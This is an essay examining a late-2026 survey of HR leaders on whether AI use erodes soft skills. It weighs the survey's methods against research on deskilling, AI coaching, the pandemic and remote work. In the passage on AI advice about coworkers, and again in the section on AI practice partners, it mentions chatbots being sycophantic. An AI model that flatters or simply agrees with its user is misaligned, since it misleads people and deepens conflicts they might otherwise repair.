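# Does AI use erode workers' soft skills? The November 2026 survey of HR leaders and the evidence

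## What the survey asked and what it found

In November 2026 General Assembly, a company that sells training in technology and AI, published a survey of 510 leaders who run human resources or employee training at large companies in six countries. Of these, 52% said that AI use is degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026), published on the trade news site IT Brief New Zealand, gives the fullest account of the results.

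The AI that most office workers use is generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Examples include chatbots and assistants built into email programs. Some of the output goes straight to other people, such as a reply to an angry client or a note to a colleague who has missed another deadline. Until recently, employees had to write these messages alone or ask a coworker for help. General Assembly asked managers whether they worry that people who no longer have to do this will get worse at it. The reported results don't measure how well any employee communicates, so they are evidence of what the managers believe, not of whether skills have declined.

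### The headline figures

Four of the results Lagonsin reports concern people skills. The headcounts below are the reported percentages multiplied by the sample size of 510.

| What the leaders said | Share | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|
| AI use is degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration | 52% | 265 |
| One of their biggest challenges in the coming year will be making sure that employees keep or develop critical thinking, communication and other soft skills despite AI | 41% | 209 |
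| Human skills are becoming more valued in their organisation | 83% | 423 |
| Demand for soft skills training will rise | 59% | 301 |

The 52% and the 41% come from different questions. The first is the share of leaders who think AI use is damaging soft skills now, and the second is the share who count soft skills among their biggest challenges for next year. A leader can hold either view without the other. A head of HR might believe that AI has made her staff worse at handling conflict, but if her company is about to merge with a rival, the merger will fill her year and she probably won't list soft skills among her biggest challenges. A head of HR at a firm that is only now giving everyone an AI assistant may have seen no damage and still rank preventing it among his biggest tasks.

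It is unclear how many leaders gave both answers. The two shares add up to 93%, so there may be no overlap, but the whole 41% could also fall within the 52%. It would therefore be a mistake to add the figures together or to treat the 41% as the seriously worried group within the 52%.

The 41% appears to top the list of challenges. Lagonsin gives 35% for the second most-cited challenge, connecting training to business results, and 33% for closing the AI skills gap. So more leaders worry about soft skills than about teaching people to use AI, even though 64% said their teams are under pressure to deliver AI training across the workforce.

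A day after Lagonsin's article, Tilo (2026) combined the two questions in *L&D leaders shift focus to skills erosion amid AI adoption*, written for the magazine Human Resources Director. The article lists protecting "degrading human skills" among the top challenges that leaders anticipate for 2027. A reader would conclude that the decline is established and that the challenge is a response to it. But the 52% is the share who believe a decline is happening, and the 41% is equally consistent with leaders hoping to prevent one.

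The 83% and 59% figures are about demand for soft skills. An employer may value tact more because AI has taken over much of the routine work, even if nobody's tact has changed. Rising demand can even make workers look deficient when their ability is the same as before, because the company now wants more from them. The 83% is compatible with the claim about degrading skills but does little to support it. Both press accounts place the figure close to that claim, which makes it easy to read as confirmation.

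### Who asked, and whom

General Assembly, the survey's sponsor, trains individuals and the staff of client businesses, so it has a commercial interest in what employers think they need to teach. Its recent products include four AI courses, which it advertised as a way to build AI skills for 2026. It started in 2011 with the aim of making technology jobs accessible to anyone and meeting the hiring needs of fast-growing technology companies, according to *Tech "Talent Wars" Are Over as More Companies Prioritize Upskilling* (2026), its press release about another of its surveys. It is a brand of LHH, which handles professional talent services for the Adecco Group, the Swiss staffing company. The Adecco Group (2026) lists LHH as one of its three global business units and, in a separate announcement, names General Assembly as one of LHH's brands.

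The press accounts speak mostly of learning and development leaders. Most of the sample probably had wider jobs than that. Lagonsin reports one result both overall and by role: 50% of respondents in dedicated learning and development posts treat course completions as a top measure of success, against 32% of those in broader HR posts who also oversee training, and 36% of the whole sample. If these two groups make up the sample, and General Assembly did not weight the answers, then the dedicated group's share *d* has to satisfy

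50*d* + 32(1 − *d*) = 36,

which gives *d* = 4/18, or about 22%. Rounding in the published percentages allows anything from about 17% to 28%. So perhaps 110 of the 510 leaders work on training full time, while the other 400 or so also deal with matters such as hiring, pay and grievances. The two groups see different things. A head of HR hears about the quarrels that went wrong, and a training manager knows more about what employees ask to learn. A breakdown of the 52% by role would be interesting for that reason, but neither report has one.

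Neither Lagonsin nor Tilo gives the exact wording of any question or the answer choices. They also don't name the six countries, give the dates of the fieldwork, state the minimum number of employees for a "large" company, or describe how General Assembly recruited its respondents.

General Assembly has supplied such details for other surveys. It worked with the polling firm Wakefield Research on a survey of 500 HR professionals who recruit technology staff, which it released in February 2026. They invited people of manager rank and above by email, collected answers online in the United States, Britain and Singapore between 29 October and 9 November 2025, and weighted the data. General Assembly's *Leaders are gaining ground on AI skills* (2025) gives the countries and job ranks of the 651 company leaders surveyed, and the months of the survey. The method note in its *Business Leaders Still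 Primarily Use AI for Simple Tasks* gives the exact date, 8 April 2026, and describes the sample as 524 American and British business leaders at companies with at least 100 employees.

That threshold of 100 employees shows why an undefined "large" is a problem. General Assembly's February release used 2,500 employees to separate larger companies from smaller ones. If the November survey used the lower figure, the 52% includes leaders at firms where the head of HR knows nearly everyone by name. If it used the higher one, most respondents would be judging thousands of people they have never met. The reports also leave open whether respondents came from a commercial survey panel or General Assembly's own client list. Leaders from a panel may think about AI training much less than the company's clients do.

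The missing question wording is the most serious gap, because the meaning of the other 48% depends on it. If the leaders could choose between "degrading", "no effect" and "improving", 52% is a strong result, since a majority chose the negative option over two alternatives. If General Assembly asked whether they agreed with a statement about degrading skills, 52% is close to an even split. If the leaders ticked boxes on a list of possible harms, the 48% includes people who had no view.

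The title of Lagonsin's article suggests that AI *training*, meaning courses that teach employees to operate the tools, does the harm. In the text, the leaders blame AI *use*, which includes use by employees who have never taken a course. None of the reported figures concerns harm from training. A company that believed the title might cancel its courses while its staff went on using AI without instruction.

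### Soft skills, thinking skills and three kinds of erosion

Soft skills are the abilities people use to deal with others at work, such as communicating, collaborating and resolving conflict. General Assembly prefers the term "human skills" and sometimes counts critical thinking among them. Critical thinking appears in the 41% question as Lagonsin reports it, but not among the examples given with the 52% figure.

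It fits better with judgment, analysis and problem framing, which means deciding what the problem is before trying to solve it. These are thinking skills. They need a separate name because a person can be strong in one kind and weak in the other, and because the evidence about AI's effect on the two differs. For instance, *Is AI killing worker cognition?* (Moody, 2026) describes surveys in which employees said that AI tools had worsened their critical thinking and affected their judgment. Those answers concern how employees reason and have no direct bearing on how they get on with colleagues, so they cannot simply be used to support the 52%.

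A single email can require both kinds of skill. Suppose a junior account manager at an advertising agency has AI write every difficult message, and a client demands a full refund because a campaign started late. The reply requires judgment to decide whether the client has a case and how much the agency can afford to give back, and a soft skill to offer half the money in a way that the client accepts without leaving the agency. AI now does much of both tasks for the account manager.

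After a year of this, her manager might conclude that AI has eroded her communication skills. That could mean she once had the skill and has lost some of it. In her first months, before the agency bought the assistant, she wrote these emails herself and became fairly good at them. Now, when the assistant goes down for a day, she writes a stiff, defensive reply and the client rings to complain. Schooling (2026), in *Who's Flying the Plane?*, gives a harmless example of this kind of loss. People used to memorize their friends' phone numbers, but once their phones stored them, they forgot the numbers so gradually that most people cannot say when it happened.

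Or she may never have had the skill. She joined the week the assistant arrived, has used it for every hard email since, and is no better at writing them than on her first day. She hasn't lost a skill, but in a few years the agency may have a senior account manager who cannot calm a client down. Schooling is more concerned about people like her, and the comparison comes from aviation. Nearly thirty years ago, an American Airlines captain named Warren Vanderburgh warned about pilots who depend on automation, calling them "children of the magenta line" after the coloured route on the cockpit display. An employee who never learns to "hand-fly" has no old ability to fall back on. HRTech Edge, in a report on a survey by the learning-software company D2L, describes how this can happen in an office. Entry-level employees traditionally learned communication and problem-solving through repetitive administrative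 and analytical tasks, and generative AI is taking over more and more of those tasks.

A year before the November survey, General Assembly had already reported that new recruits lacked soft skills, according to HRTech Cube's *General Assembly Finds Entry-Level Employees Lack Soft Skills*. That shortage may have many causes and may long predate AI. It counts as erosion in this second sense only if beginners would have had those skills if they had learned the job without AI.

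The manager might also be making a milder claim, that the account manager still has the skill but seldom uses it. When the assistant goes down, she writes as good a reply as ever. On ordinary days she doesn't bother, so her clients get polite, interchangeable messages instead of her own. Her manager could reverse this by asking her to write her own emails. Long disuse may turn into loss, but we need evidence to know whether that happens with this kind of skill, and how fast.

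Telling these cases apart requires knowing her unaided skill, meaning what she can do without AI. Suppose the agency had her write one difficult email without AI at the start of the year and another at the end, and an experienced colleague marked both out of 100 (the marks here are invented). If she had lost some of the skill, her mark might fall from 70 to 55. If she had never formed it, her mark might go from 40 to 42, which would look like no change unless the agency compared her with another beginner who learned without AI and went from 40 to 65. If she had merely stopped using the skill, she would score 70 both times, and the agency would have to look at her daily habits to notice. In all three cases, the emails she writes with AI could be better than her old ones, so the quality of her finished work is a poor guide to her skill.

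About 265 leaders said that AI use is degrading soft skills, but the wording in the press reports does not show which sense they had in mind, and some probably had more than one. "Degrading" most naturally suggests loss, as does "skills atrophy", Tilo's phrase for the wider concern. But HR leaders are responsible for whole workforces, and a workforce can get worse without anyone in it losing skills if experienced people leave and are replaced by beginners who never learned them. A leader who had noticed only that colleagues now settle disagreements through AI-drafted messages instead of talking might also have agreed with the statement. The question behind the 41% is a little clearer, because keeping a skill and developing one correspond to the first two senses, though it does not cover people who have a skill but don't use it.

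## The case that AI use erodes soft skills

Most people who think that AI is eroding soft skills start from how anyone learns to deal with other people. In its strongest form, their argument has three premises:

1. People acquire soft skills, and keep them, by practising on other people.
2. Generative AI takes over many of the occasions on which office workers get this practice.
3. Nothing else at work replaces those occasions.

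If all three are true, experienced workers will slowly get worse at handling people and beginners will never get good at it. The argument applies even if AI makes no mistakes, because the better an assistant writes, the less reason anyone has to write without it.

Daniele Grassi, General Assembly's chief executive, shares the worry. As Lagonsin reports, Grassi thinks that training departments must teach people to use AI in their particular jobs without letting their most important human skills erode. Dayforce, which sells HR software, gives more of the reasoning in a report from October 2026. *Is your organisation at risk of 'experience debt' from AI?* (Tilo, 2026) says that Dayforce surveyed nearly 7,000 people in six countries and warned of "experience debt", the later harm to a company when its people lose chances to learn by doing. The warning covers work of every kind, and the case about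 soft skills applies the same reasoning to conversations.

### How the practice disappears

If the junior account manager whose client wants a refund writes the reply herself, she has to guess how he will take it, choose her words accordingly, and learn from his answer whether she guessed right. If he is furious because her apology reads like a form letter, she will write a different one next time. When AI drafts the reply, she skips the guess and learns from his answer only how he took the AI's wording. She could still learn from the drafts, as people learn from a good colleague's letters, but she would have to read them closely. GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), a survey report from a company that sells communications software, suggests that many people don't. Of the employees who answered, 69% do not always double-check AI output for low-stakes tasks such as writing emails. In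 addition, 37% had used AI for work that requires emotional intelligence, up from 29% a year earlier, and the share who had used it for ethical or sensitive personnel matters rose from 16% to 28%.

AI also answers questions that workers would once have asked a colleague. Researchers call asking a colleague about a work problem help-seeking. According to *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), asking gets you advice, but it also shows that you couldn't solve the problem alone, and you may feel that you owe a favour. Asking a chatbot avoids both problems. The paper cites a study by Zhai and Qu in which people who got help from AI instead of colleagues felt more independent and less indebted, and so turned to AI more in future. The person with the question then gets less practice at picking a good moment to ask and admitting ignorance gracefully, and the colleague gets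 less practice at explaining things patiently.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports in research on its own staff that Claude is now the first stop for questions that used to go to colleagues. One employee said that junior people come with questions less often. Another remark, also quoted in Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025), was "I like working with people, and it's sad that I 'need' them less now". One team has made the change a rule. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* advises engineers who want to understand a piece of code to ask Claude instead of its author, because Claude has helped with every change and knowing who made one is no longer enough. These are software engineers at an AI company, so they probably use AI far more than typical office workers do. Their remarks describe less contact with colleagues, but don't show that anyone has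 become worse at dealing with them.

AI advice about other people can leave out important facts. Suppose a designer is angry that a coworker took credit for her campaign. A colleague who knows them both might point out that she left the coworker's name off the previous one, but a chatbot has only her account. It may also be sycophantic, tending to agree with its user. Chow and colleagues point to earlier research in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict, and they suggest that users may come to prefer such easy exchanges to the more demanding ones with people. If so, AI use not only takes away practice in resolving conflict but also gives workers like the designer practice in rehearsing their grievances.

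People who hold this view say beginners lose the most. A trainee who compiles the weekly sales figures by hand has to chase the finance department for a missing number and then explain to a director why sales fell. If AI compiles the figures, the trainee can skip both conversations. Rich Veldran, GoTo's chief executive, worries about young workers who have missed this stage. *Gen Z is over-relying on AI at work* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him on how earlier generations learned: "you had to do the work yourself, you had to earn your stripes".

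Veldran was talking mainly about judgment and confidence. The Work AI Institute, part of the software company Glean, comes closer to soft skills. Canadian HR Reporter's *Is AI eroding workers' skills?* summarises its researchers' warning that junior workers lose practice in breaking down messy problems and defending their thinking. Breaking down problems is a thinking skill, but defending an idea to a sceptical boss also takes a soft skill. It is hard to defend work one doesn't understand, and Moody reports a finding by the training-software firm TalentLMS that some workers use AI to produce material they could not explain if asked. Some beginners may never get a job in which to practise these skills. Angelo cites a survey by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman in which more than 40% of chief executives planned to cut junior roles.

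The third premise is that workers don't spend the time AI saves them talking to each other. If they did, none of this would matter much. The best support for the premise comes from Dayforce's survey. Half of the respondents said they must develop new skills while carrying the same workload, and only 27% had enough time in working hours to do so, Tilo reports. If AI saved them time, 40% of employees expected their bosses to fill it with more work. This figure measures expectations, not what happened, but it suggests that nobody has set aside time for the lost conversations.

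There is at least one counterexample, again at Anthropic. The team that builds Claude Code, its programming tool, found that working mainly with AI agents could become lonely, according to Fortune (2026). The team introduced hackathons, and lunches where employees program in pairs and show each other how they use the tool. Fung, who leads the team's engineering, called both a success. A defender of the third premise could reply that the lost contact came back only because someone noticed the problem and spent working time on it.

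### Vallor's argument about moral deskilling

A philosophical version of the argument, about moral character, predates today's chatbots. Shannon Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, took the idea of deskilling from the sociology of work, where it described how automated machine tools devalued machinists' skills. She argued that information technology could do the same to moral skills, and discussed automated weapons, new media and social robots as examples.

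The reasoning relies on an idea about virtue that Vallor takes largely from Aristotle. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, explains that people become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with an honest person as a model. In time they learn whom to tell, when, and how much. This know-how is a moral skill, and virtue also requires using it reliably and for the right reasons. Someone without the skill will fail even with the best intentions, so a technology that takes away opportunities to practice also puts the virtue at risk.

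Care work shows how this could happen. In *Carebots and Caregivers*, a paper on robots that look after the sick and the old, Vallor criticised philosophers for neglecting what caregiving does for the caregiver. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) sets out her later argument in more detail. A good nurse has to know what patients need and how to provide it in a way that comforts them, and can learn how to comfort them only from experience with patients. If robots do the caring, fewer people get that experience. Vallor still welcomes robots for physically and mentally exhausting tasks, provided that nurses can then spend their effort on the patients.

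Vallor makes a stronger claim about war. In passages quoted in *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023), she says that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in actual war, not in a classroom or even a simulator. She then asks what wisdom human supervisors who had never fought could offer autonomous weapons.

An office worker who approves AI drafts is in a similar position to that supervisor. The account manager is supposed to notice when a draft will offend the client, but she would have learned to do that by writing such messages herself. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a project description from the Australian National University, points out that automation usually handles the easy cases and leaves people the hard ones, yet people learn to handle hard cases by working through easy ones. In an office, AI can write a polite reply to a mildly annoyed client. When a furious client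 turns up in person, the account manager has to deal with him without the dozens of small disputes that would have prepared her.

Vallor's reasoning also fits soft skills imperfectly because they only partly overlap with moral skills. A swindler, for example, can be an excellent communicator. The argument about office work therefore requires only the part of Vallor's reasoning about know-how and can leave out character. That makes it easier to defend, but the loss it predicts is less serious.

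Hovd's objection to Vallor is harder to answer. He argues that soldiers bring moral skills with them from the rest of life, and uses one of her own examples, Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who tried to stop the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church. He is unlikely to have learned right from wrong mainly in combat. The objection applies even more strongly to offices, because few people experience war but almost everyone argues with relatives and makes up with friends. But some work conversations, such as telling a director that her figures are wrong or giving a subordinate a bad appraisal, have no close equivalent at home. A new employee who relies on AI for those has few other places to learn how to handle them.

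Vallor's argument also depends on how much practice a person needs. An autonomous weapon may remove a soldier from the battlefield entirely, but an office worker with an AI assistant still talks to people in meetings, on the phone and at lunch. Suppose she used to have ten awkward exchanges a week and AI now handles four of them (the numbers are invented). Vallor's argument doesn't establish whether the other six are enough to maintain her skill. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is "an empirical question that depends upon the particular context of use". She also notes that people in the 1920s feared that the telephone would isolate them and ruin their capacity for moral interaction. Her argument therefore helps explain how AI could erode office workers' soft skills, especially those of beginners, but it gives no reason to think that erosion is already widespread.

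### What workers say about themselves

Supporters of the erosion view often cite three 2026 surveys in which workers describe their own experience. One is GoTo's. Resume Now, which sells a résumé-writing tool, published the second, *AI and Workplace Humanity Report* (2026). Henley Business School, part of a British university, published the third, *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026). The findings below come from the sponsors' summaries, which do not give the full wording of the questions.

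| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share | What the item concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoTo | 1,250 knowledge workers in ten countries | They rely too much on AI at work | 50% | Dependence |
| GoTo | The same | AI is eroding their skills and making them less intelligent | 39% | Mainly thinking skills |
| GoTo | The same | AI has worsened their social skills at work | 31% | Soft skills |
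| Resume Now | 1,003 employed adults in the United States | Overreliance on AI reducing human skills will be a top workforce issue in 2026 | 57% | Mainly thinking skills |
| Henley Business School | 2,900 full-time workers in the UK | They worry about becoming too dependent on AI | 42% | Dependence |
| Henley Business School | The same | They worry about losing critical skills | 35% | Unclear |

GoTo ran its survey with the research agency Workplace Intelligence between November 2025 and January 2026. Press reports tend to give the sample as 2,500 people, but half of them were IT decision-makers, who answered partly different questions, so "half of employees" means about 625 people. Relying too much on AI is also different from losing a skill, since someone may rely on it for spreadsheets and still be as good with people as ever.

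The 31% is the only figure in the table that directly concerns soft skills, so it is the best support these surveys offer. About 390 employees said that AI had made them worse at dealing with people at work, and among Gen Z, the youngest group, the share was 37%. They had to judge their own past ability and decide what had changed it, which is hard to do accurately. In the same survey, 69% of employees named more collaboration with coworkers as a benefit of AI. The 31% and 69% add up to 100%, but they come from separate questions, and some people may have given both answers, since a person can work with colleagues more often and still feel clumsier in conversation.

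Resume Now polled its respondents in October 2025, through the platform Pollfish, so they were predicting the following year. It overstates the result when it reports that 57% expect reduced human skills to be *the* biggest workforce issue of 2026, because the 57% counts everyone who included reduced skills among their choices. The shares for all the options, from job losses to biased hiring, add up to 242%, so respondents must have chosen between two and three each on average. Resume Now also uses "human skills" differently from General Assembly, describing the worry as one about judgment, creativity and problem-solving, which are mostly thinking skills.

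Henley's "critical skills" could mean critical thinking or the skills that matter most in someone's job. A worker could have chosen it out of fear of forgetting how to build a financial model or how to calm customers. Either way, respondents were reporting a worry about losing skills, not an actual loss. Henley also found that 63% sometimes choose not to use AI tools when they could, so many workers still do some of the work themselves.

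The workers' 31% and the 52% of leaders in General Assembly's survey are compatible, because a head of HR could reasonably say that AI is degrading soft skills in her company if a third of the staff were affected. But most of the other figures that writers cite alongside the leaders' figure concern dependence or thinking, so they don't strengthen the case about soft skills.

### Where the other views disagree

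Critics who dispute the first premise are more likely to argue that people get enough practice at soft skills elsewhere, as Hovd does about soldiers, than that these skills need no practice.

The second premise is easier to dispute, because AI might free people to talk more. *AI in the Workplace* (2026) asked workers to imagine their future jobs. Three expected more contact with colleagues because AI would share the workload and leave time to talk, while five expected less because they would have fewer colleagues.

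People who trust in training deny the third premise. Grassi is one of them, despite sharing the worry about erosion, and says companies increasingly want to combine AI courses with practice in judgment and collaboration. That demand would be good for General Assembly's business.

Some critics accept all three premises but think the greater danger is to thinking skills, where workers report more harm. Others grant that AI could erode soft skills in the way the argument describes, but want a measurement of how much skill, if any, workers have lost.

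## The case that the danger lies elsewhere or is unproven

People doubt the erosion argument for different reasons. Some consultants and HR leaders think that AI takes over people's thinking but has little effect on how they deal with each other. Some computer scientists and psychologists think that AI can teach people to communicate, so using it more might even improve their soft skills. Others question whether soft skills have declined at all and, if so, whether the pandemic, remote work or cuts in junior hiring caused the decline.

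### Thinking skills as the greater worry

One can accept the whole erosion argument and still worry more about judgment than about tact. Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026), of the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), go further in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, arguing that AI cannot substitute for the skills that depend most on human relationships. If they are right, AI takes over few of the occasions on which workers practise those skills.

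Their evidence comes from a study of 70 senior executives in several industries and from interviews with a dozen other company leaders. Half of the 70 already see de-skilling in their organisations, and more than 60% believe it will pose a material threat within three to five years. Only one in ten companies has an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives, and a third have not explicitly discussed the problem.

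The executives rated skills by their importance to the company and by the risk from AI. They gave judgment and decision-making the highest risk score. Problem framing, which they considered the most important skill, was also among those they rated most at risk, along with creative thinking, causal analysis, and finding and evaluating solutions. They saw less risk to empathy and active listening, leadership and social influence, motivation and self-awareness, curiosity, and resilience.

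Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to what AI can replace. An employee acquires judgment by tackling a problem with incomplete information, making a decision, watching what happens and revising her idea of how things work. If AI gives her a finished answer, she skips this process. They think empathy depends on relationships, physical experience and attunement to other people's feelings, and that AI can help with these only marginally. When the junior account manager's client comes in person to demand his refund, she has to respond to him herself.

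This is persuasive about meetings but less so about writing. The account manager deals with many clients by email, where AI interrupts the same sequence because she no longer has to guess how a client will take her words. The article's ten skills also don't include communication, conflict resolution or collaboration by name, the three examples in General Assembly's 52% result. An executive could agree with both surveys by believing that employees' empathy is intact but their difficult emails are getting worse.

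An analysis in the World Economic Forum's *New Economy Skills* (2025) gives BCG's view mixed support. The job site Indeed used ratings from two AI models to sort nearly 2,900 narrowly defined work skills by how much of each generative AI could do. AI could potentially lead the work, with a person overseeing it, for only 12.7% of skills tied to empathy, leadership and teaching. Skills in another group, which includes speaking, writing and languages, were nearly six times as likely to reach that level or a higher one. This fits BCG's ranking of empathy but suggests that communication is much more exposed.

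Indeed also disagrees with BCG about thinking, putting analytical and creative thinking among the skills that AI will change least. But Indeed rated what AI can do, while BCG's executives judged what their employees would stop doing for themselves. People may well hand over analysis that AI does only passably if it saves them an hour. The skills data also date from July 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

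Other business leaders share BCG's priorities. Human Resources Director's *Entry-level roles and AI* (2026) reports that a group of senior HR leaders believe junior staff who lean on AI tools miss the judgment that experience builds. *The AI skills gap is really a 'critical thinking' gap* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a similar fear among large companies, drawing on a global survey of 1,540 board members and top executives.

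In *CHROs Must Accelerate Learning and Development* (2026), addressed to chief human resources officers, the research and advisory firm Gartner predicts that by 2030 overreliance on AI will lower the quality of decisions at 30% of enterprises. Its January announcement included no calculation behind the forecast. Gartner's HR researchers worry most about early-career employees in jobs that require a lot of judgment. These employees may not be able to tell when AI output is wrong, and AI is taking over the tasks that would have taught them. The prediction concerns decisions, so even if it comes true, we will learn little from it about how people get on with their colleagues.

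Workers' answers in GoTo's survey lean the same way, but only slightly. HR leaders don't always see a difference either. Those in the D2L survey perceived growing gaps among junior professionals in problem-solving, interpersonal and communication skills alike, eCampus News reports.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with BCG's view comes from its own executives, who also named the symptoms they associate with declining capability. The headcounts below are the published shares multiplied by 70.

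| Symptom | Share of leaders | Roughly how many | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI output without testing or challenging it | Almost 90% | Just over 60 | Thinking |
| Slower development of junior staff | 53% | 37 | Both |
| Less ownership and accountability | Over 50% | More than 35 | Both |
| Less diversity of thinking | 49% | 34 | Thinking |
| Fewer constructive debates | 43% | 30 | Both |
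| Less collaboration and teamwork | 34% | 24 | Dealing with people |
| Less mentoring, coaching and knowledge sharing | 33% | 23 | Dealing with people |

Several leaders added that employees now take their questions to a chatbot instead of their peers. Mentoring and collaboration are two of the main ways people practice empathy and active listening at work. If there is less of both, these supposedly protected skills are getting less practice, as the erosion argument predicts.

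BCG could answer that a skill that is hard to replace may still get less practice. "Relatively protected" would then mean only that empathy will fade later than judgment, and the article does call these skills more durable "for now". Another possible answer is that enough contact remains, since about two-thirds of the leaders did not cite less collaboration or less mentoring. Goel and colleagues suggest that empathy and listening can help sustain the mentoring that AI is displacing. But people learn to listen partly through mentoring, so a company that has already lost much of it may struggle to apply this remedy.

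None of these figures is precise. Even if BCG had picked its 70 executives at random, the 34% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The ranking of skills reflects what executives expect, and neither it nor General Assembly's survey is based on tests of employees. The ranking gives some reason to think that judgment is in more danger than empathy, but it barely covers written communication, where AI does so much of the work.

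### AI as a teacher of soft skills

Among other remedies, Gartner recommends that companies give junior staff simulators run by generative AI, where they can build skills and judgment in realistic situations without risk. Several researchers have proposed the same for soft skills. They think people can practise these skills without other people, and that AI could replace some of the practice it takes away.

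Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models*, start from the premise that most people never had good practice in social skills, a point that defenders of the erosion argument seldom mention. Social skills are interactive, so learners can get only so far by reading about them or watching others. They also need deliberate practice with feedback. Expert coaches can provide it, but they are expensive and there are too few of them. Friends and coworkers can help only if they have experience themselves. When people learn on the job, others bear the consequences of their mistakes, as when a new manager tries to settle a real quarrel for the first time. People from disadvantaged groups tend to have the fewest opportunities to learn.

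Their solution pairs an "AI Partner", which plays the other person in a difficult conversation, with an "AI Mentor", which gives the learner feedback based on expert knowledge of the skill. The account manager could spend twenty minutes with a simulated client who wants his money back. She could apologize, see the apology fail, learn why, and try a different one without the agency losing a client.

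The simulated client does not have to be perfect for this to work. Ziems and colleagues point out that programmers find their own mistakes by explaining their code to a rubber duck. Medical students practise on "standardised patients", people trained to act out an illness, and can learn as much from them as from expert practitioners. But Ziems and colleagues concede that the AI partners of 2024 resembled untrained peers acting out unfamiliar situations and could lapse into caricature. Sycophancy would be another problem, because an AI client that forgave the agency after one weak apology would teach the account manager that such apologies are enough.

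In an experiment reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that feedback from an AI coach improved how people expressed empathy in text. They also argue that people should cultivate this skill in themselves rather than outsource it to AI. Someone can therefore support using AI as a coach and still agree with General Assembly's respondents that using it as a ghostwriter is a threat.

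AI might also teach by example, without any practice. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had practised writing cover letters using an AI tool with people who had only seen a cover letter written by AI. The second group performed as well as the first. The researchers suggest that AI can help because it provides good examples suited to the individual. A beginner at the agency could learn from AI's reply to her client as she would from a senior colleague's, which the colleague rarely has time to write.

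This directly challenges the idea that people must practise a soft skill to acquire it, at least for writing. But a cover letter is an easy case, because the writer does not have to respond to the employer in real time. Reading examples alone would probably not teach someone to stay calm with a shouting client.

The harder problem for this view is that people mostly use AI at work to get tasks done. An account manager with eleven unanswered emails will send the AI's draft. To use an AI partner, she has to set time aside when no client is waiting, and few workers in Dayforce's survey had such time. She may learn something from the drafts she sends, but only if she reads them closely, which many employees probably don't. Lira and colleagues describe their findings as an "existence proof" that AI can improve learning. That is enough to refute the claim that AI always weakens skills, but the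 leaders in General Assembly's survey were judging ordinary use.

### The pandemic, remote work and hiring

Sceptics can accept that soft skills need practice, that AI takes some of it away and that nothing at work replaces it, and still deny that this shows skills have already declined. The argument gives a reason to expect some decline but not its size, which a survey of opinions cannot measure. Leaders can also misjudge change, for instance by remembering earlier recruits as better than they were. Even if communication has become worse, AI may not be the cause, because other things in offices have also changed since 2019.

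Employers complained about young people's communication long before chatbots. In a 2014 British Chambers of Commerce survey of 3,000 firms, half said that young people lacked basic skills such as communication, according to the business magazine Raconteur. Two years before its latest survey, General Assembly found that only 12% of mid-level executives considered entry-level workers adequately prepared, and managers mainly blamed a lack of soft skills, Fortune (2024) reported. If about half of employers are dissatisfied in any given year, they may attribute their usual dissatisfaction to AI when a survey question mentions it.

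Many employers have blamed the pandemic instead. The Irish Times' *Covid graduates struggle with teamwork* (2023) reports that Deloitte and PwC, two of Britain's largest graduate recruiters, had noticed weaker teamwork and communication in their newest staff than in earlier cohorts. ChatGPT had been available for only about five months, and these recruits had spent part of their school or university years in lockdown. Jackie Henry, a managing partner at Deloitte, said many of them struggled with teamwork because they were used to working in isolation. Going Concern's *From 'Think Like a Manager' to 'Please Make Eye Contact'* reports that PwC was still giving a later intake separate training in resilience and communication, and still suspected that the pandemic was the cause.

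BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, tracked more than 351,000 people from 2019 to 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Why some workforce skills have not bounced back since 2019* (2026) reports that all the human skills BetterUp followed fell sharply between 2019 and 2021 and had not recovered nearly five years later. Generative AI was not yet in general use in 2021, so it cannot have caused that fall, though it might be one reason the skills have not recovered. The article mentions concern about AI, but also lists stress after the pandemic, economic insecurity, hybrid work and burnout.

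BetterUp's data have their own weakness, since people rated themselves. The declines were also modest. According to the World Economic Forum white paper, teaching and resilience fell by a little over 5%, and empathy and active listening by less than 2%. The white paper is also inconsistent about what fell, describing the data variously as people's skill levels, their use of the skills and the perceived importance of the skills. Someone who worked alone at home for a year would use her teaching skills less even if she could teach as well as ever.

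Better evidence exists for remote work. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American online retailer. Before an engineer's code goes live there, colleagues review it and write comments on it. Some engineers sat in the same building as their whole team. Others belonged to teams spread over two buildings, about ten minutes' walk apart. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments on each program than those on the split teams. In 2020 the offices closed and everyone worked from home, and the gap shrank to 7.1%. The difference between the two gaps,

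23.9 − 7.1 = 16.8 percentage points,

is an estimate of what sitting together had added. It assumes that without the closures, feedback would have changed in the same way on both kinds of team. When the economists also allowed for lasting differences between individual engineers, the estimate rose to 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, which makes it less likely that the engineers who sat together simply had work that needed more feedback at the time.

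Much of this feedback came from conversation. Engineers who sat with their teams asked 48% more follow-up questions, and this difference also disappeared when the offices closed. Young engineers and new hires lost the most, and there was no detectable effect on the others. Women who lost contact with their teams got feedback from about 15% fewer people per program, apparently because they were more reluctant to ask from a distance. When even one team member worked in another building, the teammates who still sat together exchanged 14.5% less feedback, probably because the whole team moved its meetings online.

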